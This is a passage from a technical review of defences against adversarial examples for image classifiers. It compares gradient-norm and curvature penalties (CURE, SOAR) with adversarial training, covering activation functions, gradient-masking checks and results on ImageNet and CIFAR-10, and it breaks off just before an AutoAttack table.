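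| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, $1/255$ | AutoAttack, $2/255$ | AutoAttack, $4/255$ | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, trained at $4/255$ | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At $4/255$ the penalized network reaches 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy and takes 63% of the training time per batch. The gap widens with the size of the ball, from 0.42 points at $1/255$ to 1.18 and then 4.54. A penalty that acts only at the centre of the ball should produce this pattern. The two smaller gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage because, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge, adversarial training at a smaller $\epsilon$ might have done better at those radii. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10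 points for every $\epsilon$ up to $32/255$.

A stronger penalty closes little of the gap. After 30 more epochs with penalty weights of 0.6 and 1.4, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. To first order, those weights correspond to a ball of radius greater than $9/255$.

The penalty was also more stable than one-step adversarial training. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the two are equivalent to first order, apart from the penalty's weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same Swin architecture on FGSM examples with random starting points, which had prevented catastrophic overfitting for Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10. This time, catastrophic overfitting set in after epoch 43 of 100. At epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalized network never collapsed, and even just before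 the FGSM-trained network did, the penalized one was 0.8 points more accurate under ten-step PGD. The penalty is probably more stable because a network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by curving the loss near the image, but this doesn't reduce a penalty on the slope at the image.

### Replacing ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the role of the activation function on ResNet-50, which normally uses ReLU and takes less time to train. They replaced ReLU with one of two smooth functions with a similar overall shape. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU multiplies it by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each network, including the one with ReLU, for three epochs. They then trained one copy of each network for 50 epochs with three-step PGD and another with the gradient penalty,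 this time with equal weights of 0.5.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A smooth activation raises robust accuracy by about 23 points when training uses the gradient penalty, and by between one and two points with adversarial training. With GELU or SiLU, the penalty comes within three points of adversarial training in robust accuracy and has slightly higher clean accuracy.

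Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute ReLU's failure to an optimization problem. Gradient descent on the penalty uses the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so this derivative can be a poor guide to reducing the penalty.

A single unit shows the difficulty. Suppose a network contains the term $v \max(0,\, wx + b)$. Its slope with respect to $x$ is $vw$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A small change in $b$ doesn't change the slope in either state, so the penalty's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, even if a slightly larger change would switch the unit off and remove the slope. The optimizer can reduce the penalty only by shrinking $v$ or $w$, which the classification may also depend on. With a smooth activation $s$, the slope is $vw\,s'(wx+b)$ and its derivative with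 respect to $b$ is $vw\,s''(wx+b)$. This derivative isn't zero near the threshold, so the optimizer can lower the slope gradually by adjusting $b$.

Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because it differentiates the loss and not its gradient, and the loss of a ReLU network changes continuously with the weights. That fits the small effect of the activation function in the last column. When the penalty on smooth networks was strong enough to compete with adversarial training, accuracy crashed unless Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a low initial learning rate.

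The experiment leaves open whether ReLU networks would also be vulnerable if the optimization succeeded. ReLU's kinks could undermine a gradient penalty by preventing the optimizer from reducing it, or by letting the loss stay flat at the training images and rise sharply just beyond them. In the second case, clean accuracy should be high and then fall under attack. But the ReLU network classified only 16.94% of clean images correctly, so it performed poorly even without an attack. Of the images it classified correctly, about 40% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 50% for the GELU network. Because GELU removes both problems, the experiment cannot determine how much of the 23-point gain comes from removing each.

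One could separate the two by weakening the penalty until a ReLU network reaches about 60% clean accuracy, then comparing its gradients and linearization error with those of a GELU network. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks stayed accurate on clean images and became fairly robust, which is some evidence that ReLU networks can learn under a gradient penalty. Their finite-difference penalty may have helped because it compares the loss at two points along a fixed direction, so it changes continuously with the weights even in a ReLU network.

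Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply an activation function bends and measured accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robustness was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10 and declined on either side, so the smoothest activations were not the most robust. The largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, so both are smoother than the most robust range.

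However, Yu, Su and Zhu studied only adversarial training, with one run per setting, and they attribute the decline at high values to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. The best value for a gradient penalty may well be different. Their family of functions could be used to test this, because it includes SiLU and approaches ReLU as the bend sharpens. If optimization is the problem, clean accuracy under the penalty should start to fall at some point between SiLU and ReLU.

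### Checks for masked gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked through the checklist of Carlini and colleagues on the penalized Swin-B. At $4/255$ the attacks left the following accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| PGD, 100 steps, following the gradient's own direction | 65% |
| Examples computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B | 63.59% |
| PGD, 100 steps, following the gradient's signs | 54% |
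| AutoAttack | 51.58% |

The direct attack beat the transferred examples by almost ten points, the opposite of what Papernot and colleagues saw in masked networks. A second test with examples from the unpenalized Swin-B would have been informative.

The attacks also appeared to have converged, because doubling the iterations of every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. As $\epsilon$ grew, accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero.

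A gradient penalty could also lower the loss gradient by saturating the softmax, but there is evidence against that here. Adding two attacks to the standard set raised the success rate by only 0.08 points, and one of them was APGD with the untargeted DLR loss, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The training recipe also includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1 and so penalizes extremely large logits.

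The gradients at misclassified images support the same conclusion. In the network with the stronger penalty, many of these images had small loss gradients, whereas in the adversarially trained network nearly all had large ones. The loss gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, and $p-y$ cannot be close to zero when the image is misclassified. A small gradient at such an image therefore means that the differences between the logits change slowly there.

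Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat AutoAttack as their adaptive attack because it includes attacks that don't depend on the cross-entropy gradient, but they don't report an attack designed for this penalty, such as one that starts near the edge of the ball and uses a margin loss. They also report only AutoAttack's combined result, so it isn't clear how many images Square Attack alone would have broken.

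An independent test supports the main figure. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of many robust ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. Two of them, including a larger Swin-L, were penalized networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had released through RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The table compares these two with adversarially trained networks of the same architectures.

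| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B, gradient penalty | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Swin-B, adversarial (2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, adversarial (2024) | 77.6% | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L, gradient penalty | 79.6% | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| Swin-L, adversarial (2024) | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| Swin-L, adversarial, used to generate test images | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

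The 53.1% for the penalized Swin-B is within sampling error of the original 51.58%. The penalized networks lose 2.5 and 3.4 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack. The 19 other networks that Reznik and colleagues tested lose between 1.1 and 6.0 points, so the penalized ones don't stand out. If their gradients were unusually misleading, AutoAttack's other loss functions and its gradient-free attack would probably lower their accuracy more than that of the other networks.

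The penalized Swin-B scores 14 points above one adversarially trained Swin-B and almost five points below another, so the details of adversarial training matter more here than the choice between it and the penalty. With Swin-L, the penalty scores about six or seven points below adversarial training. Using the larger network improved results with adversarial training at least as much as it improved results with the penalty.

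Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) included the released networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each network, they changed random noise until the network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 80% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images occupied. Across their ImageNet networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose. They took robust accuracy from the leaderboard and did not run a new attack on the penalized networks.

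### The CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 300 epochs with each method and attacked each trained network with perturbations of size up to $8/255$. The PGD attack used 50 steps and five random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% |

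Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the penalized network's accuracy by 7.06 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.80. Drops this large show that this PGD attack missed many adversarial examples on both networks. Since the drops are nearly equal, they aren't a sign that the penalty in particular masks gradients.

The penalized network is almost eight points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean images and 2.45 points less accurate under AutoAttack. This comparison favours the penalized network because the adversarially trained baseline is weak. The older network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The row for adversarial training also lists its $\epsilon$ as 4, although the experiment is supposed to use $8/255$. If the label is right, the baseline was trained against smaller perturbations than the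 test uses.

This experiment may also complicate the account of activations. This architecture, PreActResNet-18, normally uses ReLU units, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention replacing them. If they were kept, a ReLU network fitted the penalty well enough to come close to adversarial training, and the collapse on ResNet-50 must have also depended on something besides the ReLU units, such as the dataset, the initial weights or the frozen normalization layers.

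### Gradients that follow edges

The loss gradients of the penalized Swin-B look like faint versions of the images, much as those of adversarially trained networks do. They are largest along edges, where neighbouring pixels differ most. The correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength was +0.57 in both robust networks and −0.44 in the ordinary one.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align its gradients with edges, without penalizing the size of the gradients. For each image, they picked one of the likely classes at random and rewarded similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the image's edges. The network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at $4/255$, far better than JARN's 0.26% on CIFAR-10.

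They take the result as evidence that this resemblance directly causes robustness, but their failed attempts suggest a narrower conclusion. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute values with the edges, training succeeded and the gradients looked right, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. A network can therefore be vulnerable even when its gradients are large in the right places, and robustness appeared only when the gradients were also smooth. *DeepDefense*, a related 2025 proposal, aligns input gradients with the network's internal features at several layers. It reports gains under gradient-based and optimization-based attacks, but masked gradients can hinder both kinds of attack, so these gains are weaker evidence than gains under AutoAttack.

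### From the clean image to the attacked one

AutoAttack measures how many images a network still classifies correctly under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how the loss behaves inside the ball, which AutoAttack does not measure, for the ordinary, penalized and adversarially trained Swin-B. The first three rows of the table are averages over 3,200 clean validation images, and the last is an average over 10,000.

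| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | about $10^6$ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Curvature divided by gradient norm | about $10^4$ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Local linearity error | $3.55 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $0.82 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The two robust networks are almost indistinguishable at the clean images. The penalty contains no term for curvature, yet it reduced curvature as much as adversarial training did. These are validation images, so the flatness isn't confined to the training set. But the adversarially trained network is 4.54 points more robust, even though the two would seem equally robust from the first three rows alone.

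The difference appears away from the clean image. For each of 1,000 validation images $x$, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran five-step PGD at $4/255$ to find an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$. They then moved in a straight line from one to the other,

$$x(t) = x + t\,(x_{\text{adv}} - x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and recorded the loss, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and the curvature relative to the gradient.

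The ordinary network's loss soon passed 6.9, the value for guessing at random among 1,000 classes. The loss and gradient also rose considerably in both robust networks, but far less than in the ordinary one. The penalized network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained network very close to the clean image, but a higher loss farther out. Its gradient started at about the same size and soon became larger, and its curvature spiked a short distance from the clean image.

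The penalty leaves the loss flatter at the data point than in the rest of the ball, as its critics suspected, but the effect is modest. Farther along the line, the penalized network's loss stayed much closer to that of the adversarially trained network than to that of the ordinary network. If the penalty had flattened only the immediate surroundings of each image, the loss would have climbed roughly as it did in the ordinary network. The extra steepness away from the data point also fits the results under AutoAttack, where the penalized network nearly matched the adversarially trained one at $1/255$ but fell behind at $4/255$.

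Five-step PGD is a weak attack, and a stronger one might find steeper directions. The curvature estimates along the line are rough because they used only two iterations of the usual numerical method. Averages can also mislead. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found, across several networks, that neither the size nor the smoothness of the average loss along 20-step PGD attacks reliably distinguished stronger networks from weaker ones. For two adversarially trained networks, the final average losses differed by only 0.052. The walk helps explain the gap in robust accuracy, but it couldn't replace the attacks used to measure that gap.

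The local linearity error in the last row covers more of the ball, but in random directions. It takes two random perturbations $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ with every pixel change between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, picks a random point on the line between them, and compares the loss there with the value that a straight line would give:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\alpha\,\ell(x+\eta_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x+\eta_2) - \ell\big(x+\alpha\eta_1+(1-\alpha)\eta_2\big)\big|^2.$$

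By this measure the penalized network is about 190 times closer to linear than the ordinary one, but its error is still 2.3 times that of the adversarially trained network. The walk and AutoAttack give the same ranking.

The values are a poor guide to the worst case. In the ordinary network, an average squared error of 0.00355 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.06 in the loss, but five steps of PGD raised the same network's loss above 6.9. Random points mostly miss the directions an attacker would choose, which is also why Finlay and Oberman's sampled bounds failed.

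### The penalty at perturbed inputs

If the problem lies away from the clean image, the penalty could be applied there. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried this in two ways. They trained the penalized Swin-B for ten more epochs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $4/255$ added to each image. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% to 52.04%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. They also applied the penalty at adversarial examples from three-step PGD and reached 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training.

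The second result is a smaller gain than it appears because that network started from the adversarially trained weights, not the penalized ones, and trained for one more epoch. The relevant improvement is therefore 0.37 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.58 points. The experiment shows that a gradient penalty can slightly increase the robustness of an adversarially trained network, but not that moving the penalty would close the gap for a network that began without adversarial training. Searching for adversarial examples also brings back the computation that the penalty was meant to avoid. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, had also written that a gradient penalty increases robustness when combined with adversarial training.

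*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit. The method computes perturbations from a linear approximation of the network instead of input gradients, so training needs no iterative search. The paper measures a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length as a fraction of the image's length. The resulting networks matched three-step PGD training up to a fraction of 0.02, and 40-step training up to 0.012. They fell behind at larger sizes, which the paper attributes to the approximation being accurate only near the original input.

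## Curvature penalties

A gradient-norm penalty can be close to zero at an image while the loss a short distance away is high, because the gradient may grow quickly in between. A curvature penalty discourages that growth. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed one after finding that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. They asked whether low curvature alone would make a network robust.

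### How adversarial training changes curvature

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has 3,072 eigenvalues, and each one measures how fast the slope changes along one direction. If they were all zero, the loss would be linear near the image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) normally on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. Starting from the trained network, rather than from scratch, let them attribute any change in curvature to the adversarial examples. They averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 test images. The original network had a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. In their plots, the vertical axis runs up to 4 for the original network and 0.06 for the fine-tuned one.

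They also measured the accuracy of both networks at $\epsilon = 4/255$:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, PGD does far better than FGSM because the gradient at the image predicts the loss poorly even a short distance away. On the fine-tuned network, FGSM's single step does nearly as well as PGD's twenty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the simple attack is good enough on the more robust network. They also present the result as a correction to Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The gap between 38.0% and 0.2% suggests that the loss of an ordinary network is far from linear at this radius.

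### A bound on the nearest adversarial example

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion. They consider two classes, so the network is correct while its loss is below $t = \ln 2$. Let $c = t - \ell(x)$ be the gap to that threshold, $g$ the gradient at the image, $\nu \ge 0$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $u$ the corresponding unit eigenvector. Let $r^*$ be the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the quadratic model up to the threshold. A loss that starts with slope $s$ and has constant curvature $\nu$ rises by $c$ over the distance

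$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}.$$

Their Theorem 1 bounds the perturbation by applying this formula to two slopes:

$$D(\|g\|) \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; D(|g^\top u|).$$

A perturbation of length $\alpha$ raises the linear part by at most $\|g\|\alpha$ and the quadratic part by at most $\nu\alpha^2/2$. It cannot succeed unless these add up to at least $c$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound. The upper bound is the distance an attacker needs when moving straight along $u$.

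Take an image with $c = 0.5$, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 82%. Let the gradient have length 1 and $|g^\top u| = 0.5$.

| Largest curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distance if the gradient were zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows. The last column, $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, shows how little a gradient-norm penalty can achieve on a highly curved loss. At $\nu = 100$, reducing the gradient to zero moves the nearest adversarial example from a distance of a little over 0.09 to 0.1.

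The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along $u$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The theorem describes the quadratic model, though, and does not show how accurate that model is. In the logistic example with $k = 100$, it places the nearest adversarial example 1.7 away, when the true distance is 0.1. The theorem also compares networks with the same loss and gradient at the image, whereas training changes the loss, gradient and curvature together.

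### From the Hessian to a single step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then designed a penalty, curvature regularization or CURE, to produce low curvature without adversarial examples. They derived it in four steps.

1. Penalize the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the squared Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F^2$, the sum of all squared entries of the Hessian.
2. Avoid computing the Hessian, which has over nine million entries, by using the identity $\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2$, where $z$ is a random vector of independent standard normal numbers.
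3. Approximate the product $Hz$ by the change in gradient over a short step, $\big(\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\big)/h$.
4. Replace the random vectors by one direction in which the curvature is probably high, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length.

This gives the penalty $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$, with the factor $1/h^2$ absorbed into its weight.

The fourth step makes the method computationally practical. If one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is much larger than all the others, a random unit vector gives $\|Hz\|^2 \approx \lambda^2/3072$ on average, so the curvature would barely show up in a single random sample. A unit vector along the gradient, with the alignment of 0.43 measured in the original network, gives about $0.18\,\lambda^2$, or nearly 570 times as much. Using the gradient itself instead of its signs gave almost identical results.

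The finite step in the third line also lets the penalty register ReLU kinks, which an exact second derivative would miss.

CURE does not fully isolate curvature. When the network classifies an image confidently, $\nabla\ell(x)$ is close to zero, so the penalty is close to $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)\|^2$, which is effectively a gradient-norm penalty at a shifted point. If the loss is saturated at both points, both gradients vanish and so does the penalty.

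### How far the step reaches

The step length $h$ determines how much of the perturbation ball CURE covers. Because $z$ is a unit vector with 3,072 entries of equal magnitude, a step of length $h$ changes each pixel value by $h/\sqrt{3072}$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $h = 1.5$ for CIFAR-10 and give the pixel range as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step changes each value by 0.027, while the attacker may change it by up to 8. The penalty would therefore compare gradients across only the first 0.3% of the distance to the edge of the ball.

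Much image-classification code instead scales pixels to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, the same $h$ changes each value by 0.027 of the full range, or 6.9 grey levels, and the step covers 86% of the way. Standardized pixels, which are also common, would fall in between. In the PyTorch forum thread *Recreating CURE curvature regularizer*, a user trying to rebuild the method posted the central line of an existing implementation. The line differentiates the difference between the two losses with respect to the input, which matches the formula, but it works on any pixel scale, so it doesn't show which one was used.

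The published eigenvalues suggest the smaller range. By the theorem, a curvature of 4 means that an adversarial example lies at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2/4} \approx 0.59$ away, however small the gradient is. If the unit were one grey level, this would be an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.0023 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, about a fiftieth of the 0.12 average that Finlay and Oberman found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If pixels ran from 0 to 1 or were standardized, 0.59 would be a reasonable upper limit. The argument is rough, because a few very curved images can dominate an average over 100. Still, it makes a step of several grey levels, or at least one, more likely than a step of 0.027 grey levels.

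The difference affects what we can claim about CURE. With a step of 0.027 grey levels, the penalty would cover less than 1% of the attacker's path, and any robustness farther out would have to come from how the network generalizes. With a step of 6.9 grey levels, the shifted point is nearly a full-strength FGSM example, and the penalty directly penalizes change in the gradient across most of that path.

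Either way, the penalty uses two points on one line. The loss could rise and fall between them, or curve in other directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues have some evidence on the other directions. During training, they estimated $\|H\|_F$ with 100 random vectors per image, and the estimate fell along with the curvature in the penalized direction.

### Results and masking checks for CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to two normally trained networks, a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28×10. They fine-tuned each for 20 epochs, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at $8/255$. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

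| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a larger $\epsilon$ of 12/255 and ten-step PGD, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report accuracies of 28.4% for CURE and 0.9% for ordinary training, compared with 33% published elsewhere for adversarial training. CURE is 4.4 to 7.4 points worse than adversarial training in these three comparisons, although their abstract describes it as on par. They suggest that the gap may come from higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or from a poor choice of $h$ and the penalty's weight.

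CURE needs two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for training with a strong attack, and runs for only 20 epochs. So it achieved most of the benefit with much less compute, at least against this attack.

They checked for masked gradients on the WideResNet:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| PGD, 20 steps | 41.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 41.1% |
| SPSA | 44.5% |

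Extra steps made almost no difference, and the gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, as it should when gradients are informative. They also compared SPSA with 100-step PGD image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, by plotting the correct class's lead after each attack for 1,000 test images. The two leads were nearly equal for most images, and SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation for only a few.

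These checks are better than most from 2018. SPSA normally uses a margin loss, so if saturation had made PGD miss many adversarial examples, SPSA should have found more of them. But SPSA can be weak with few samples. AutoAttack did not exist yet, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not report attacks that used many random restarts, targeted each wrong class in turn, or transferred examples from the unpenalized network.

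They conclude that the fall in curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks and isn't a by-product. CURE makes that more plausible, since it needs no training on adversarial images. However, its penalty also limits the size of the gradient at the shifted point, so the experiment can't show that lower curvature alone made the networks robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later got equally low curvature by penalizing the gradient's size.

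Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, could not reproduce the method's published results with either an open implementation or their own code. They proposed a different curvature penalty, the second-order adversarial regularizer (SOAR), which explicitly includes the gradient.

### SOAR: a bound on the second-order loss

Ma and colleagues begin with a linear regression on $d$ inputs. The correct output depends on one input, and the others are always zero in the data. Gradient descent finds the right weight for the useful input but never changes the random initial weights on the rest. The squared error is then zero at every data point. Its input gradient is proportional to the error, so it is also zero, and a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce.

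An attacker who changes the unused inputs can still shift the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the leftover weights' absolute values. With 3,072 inputs, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 0.77. A second-order penalty can remove the leftover weights because the second derivative of the squared error depends on them and doesn't vanish when the error does.

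For a neural network, Ma and colleagues start from the worst case of the quadratic model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so they bound it from above.

1. They enlarge the ball. Every perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ also lies in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at $8/255$.
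2. They append the number 1 to $\delta$, so that one matrix $M$ holds both derivatives:

$$g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}\delta\\1\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}\delta\\1\end{bmatrix}-\tfrac12, \qquad M=\begin{bmatrix}H&g\\g^\top&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

3. The extended vector has a squared length of at most $d\epsilon^2+1$, so the quadratic form is at most $(d\epsilon^2+1)\,\|M\|_F$.
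4. They estimate $\|M\|_F$ by the length of $Mz$ for a random normal vector $z$, using a finite difference of gradients in place of $Hz$.

The penalty is therefore $\tfrac12(d\epsilon^2+1)\,\|Mz\|$. Ma and colleagues make a slip in the fourth step, where they use the average length of $Mz$. The average squared length equals $\|M\|_F^2$, but the average length can be up to 20% smaller than $\|M\|_F$, so their formula is not strictly an upper bound, even on the quadratic model.

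In practice the first step matters more, because the enlarged ball contains many perturbations that the attacker isn't allowed to use. Ma and colleagues estimated the worst loss in each ball with PGD. At the end of training the estimate was 7.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ ball and 20.15 in the $\ell_2$ ball that encloses it.

Unlike CURE, SOAR takes its finite difference in a random direction. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the step has length 0.01, the same as in Finlay and Oberman's penalty. This changes a typical pixel by less than a hundredth of the $8/255$ allowed to the attacker.

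### Saturation and the shifted starting point

Ma and colleagues' first version computed both derivatives at the training image, and it failed through saturation. They explain the failure with logistic regression. Let $w$ be the weights, $p$ the predicted probability of class 1 and $y$ the label, 0 or 1. Then

$$\nabla\ell = (p-y)\,w, \qquad H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

A confident correct prediction makes both $p-y$ and $p(1-p)$ almost zero. The penalty then vanishes without any reduction in $w$, which determines how strongly a perturbation moves the output. Adding a second-derivative term doesn't help, because the same confidence makes that term vanish too.

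Deep ReLU networks have the same problem. Away from the kinks, the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is $J^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The middle matrix goes to zero as one probability approaches 1.

The remedy is to compute the derivatives at points where the network is less confident. For each training image, Ma and colleagues pick a random point in the ball of radius $\epsilon/2$, take one step of $\epsilon/2$ along the sign of the gradient, and project the result back into the ball. They compute the penalty at this new point and allot it the remaining $\epsilon/2$.

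They compared three starting points, all on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. The transferred examples come from an ordinary network of the same architecture. Confidence is the highest class probability, averaged over clean test images.

| Derivatives computed at | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Transferred PGD examples | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The image | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% | 99.99% |
| A random nearby point | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% | 99.98% |
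| A one-step adversarial example | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% | 97.71% |

The first two rows clearly show gradient masking. Direct PGD hardly lowers the accuracy, but adversarial examples made for another network bring it close to zero. In the network penalized at the image itself, only 1,043 of the 3,072 gradient entries were nonzero on average, compared with 3,069 in the network trained with the one-step starting point.

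The shift also makes SOAR partly a form of adversarial training. The full objective adds the penalty to the ordinary loss at the shifted point, so the network trains on half-strength FGSM-like examples, and its robustness can't all be credited to the penalty.

### SOAR under PGD

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-10, a small ten-layer residual network. They removed batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations, because SOAR gave no meaningful robustness when the network included it. They began with ordinary training and had to tune the learning rate to avoid a sudden loss of accuracy late in training. For comparison, they trained the same network with ten-step PGD, with TRADES, and with FOAR, a first-order version of SOAR that uses the same one-step starting point.

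| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SimBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 80.64% | 42.86% | 42.17% | 47.27% |
| TRADES | 75.61% | 45.38% | 45.16% | 47.67% |
| FOAR | 65.84% | 32.28% | 31.89% | 35.97% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 54.69% | 68.57% |

By these figures, SOAR beats adversarial training by about 13 points and has higher clean accuracy. It also seems to pass the usual checks. Fifty random restarts lowered its accuracy only to 54.20%. SimBA, a gradient-free attack, and transferred examples were both less effective than PGD. An attack with $\epsilon = 1$, which can replace the image completely, reduced accuracy to 0%.

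The $\ell_2$ version of SOAR kept 66.81% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.47 and 56.89% at 1.74, while the adversarially trained network fell from 62.03% to 28.09%. SOAR's small drop should have looked suspicious. When accuracy falls so little as the radius nearly quadruples, the network may be very robust, but more often the attack's optimization has stalled.

### SOAR under AutoAttack

Ma and colleagues then ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately, at three values of $\epsilon$:

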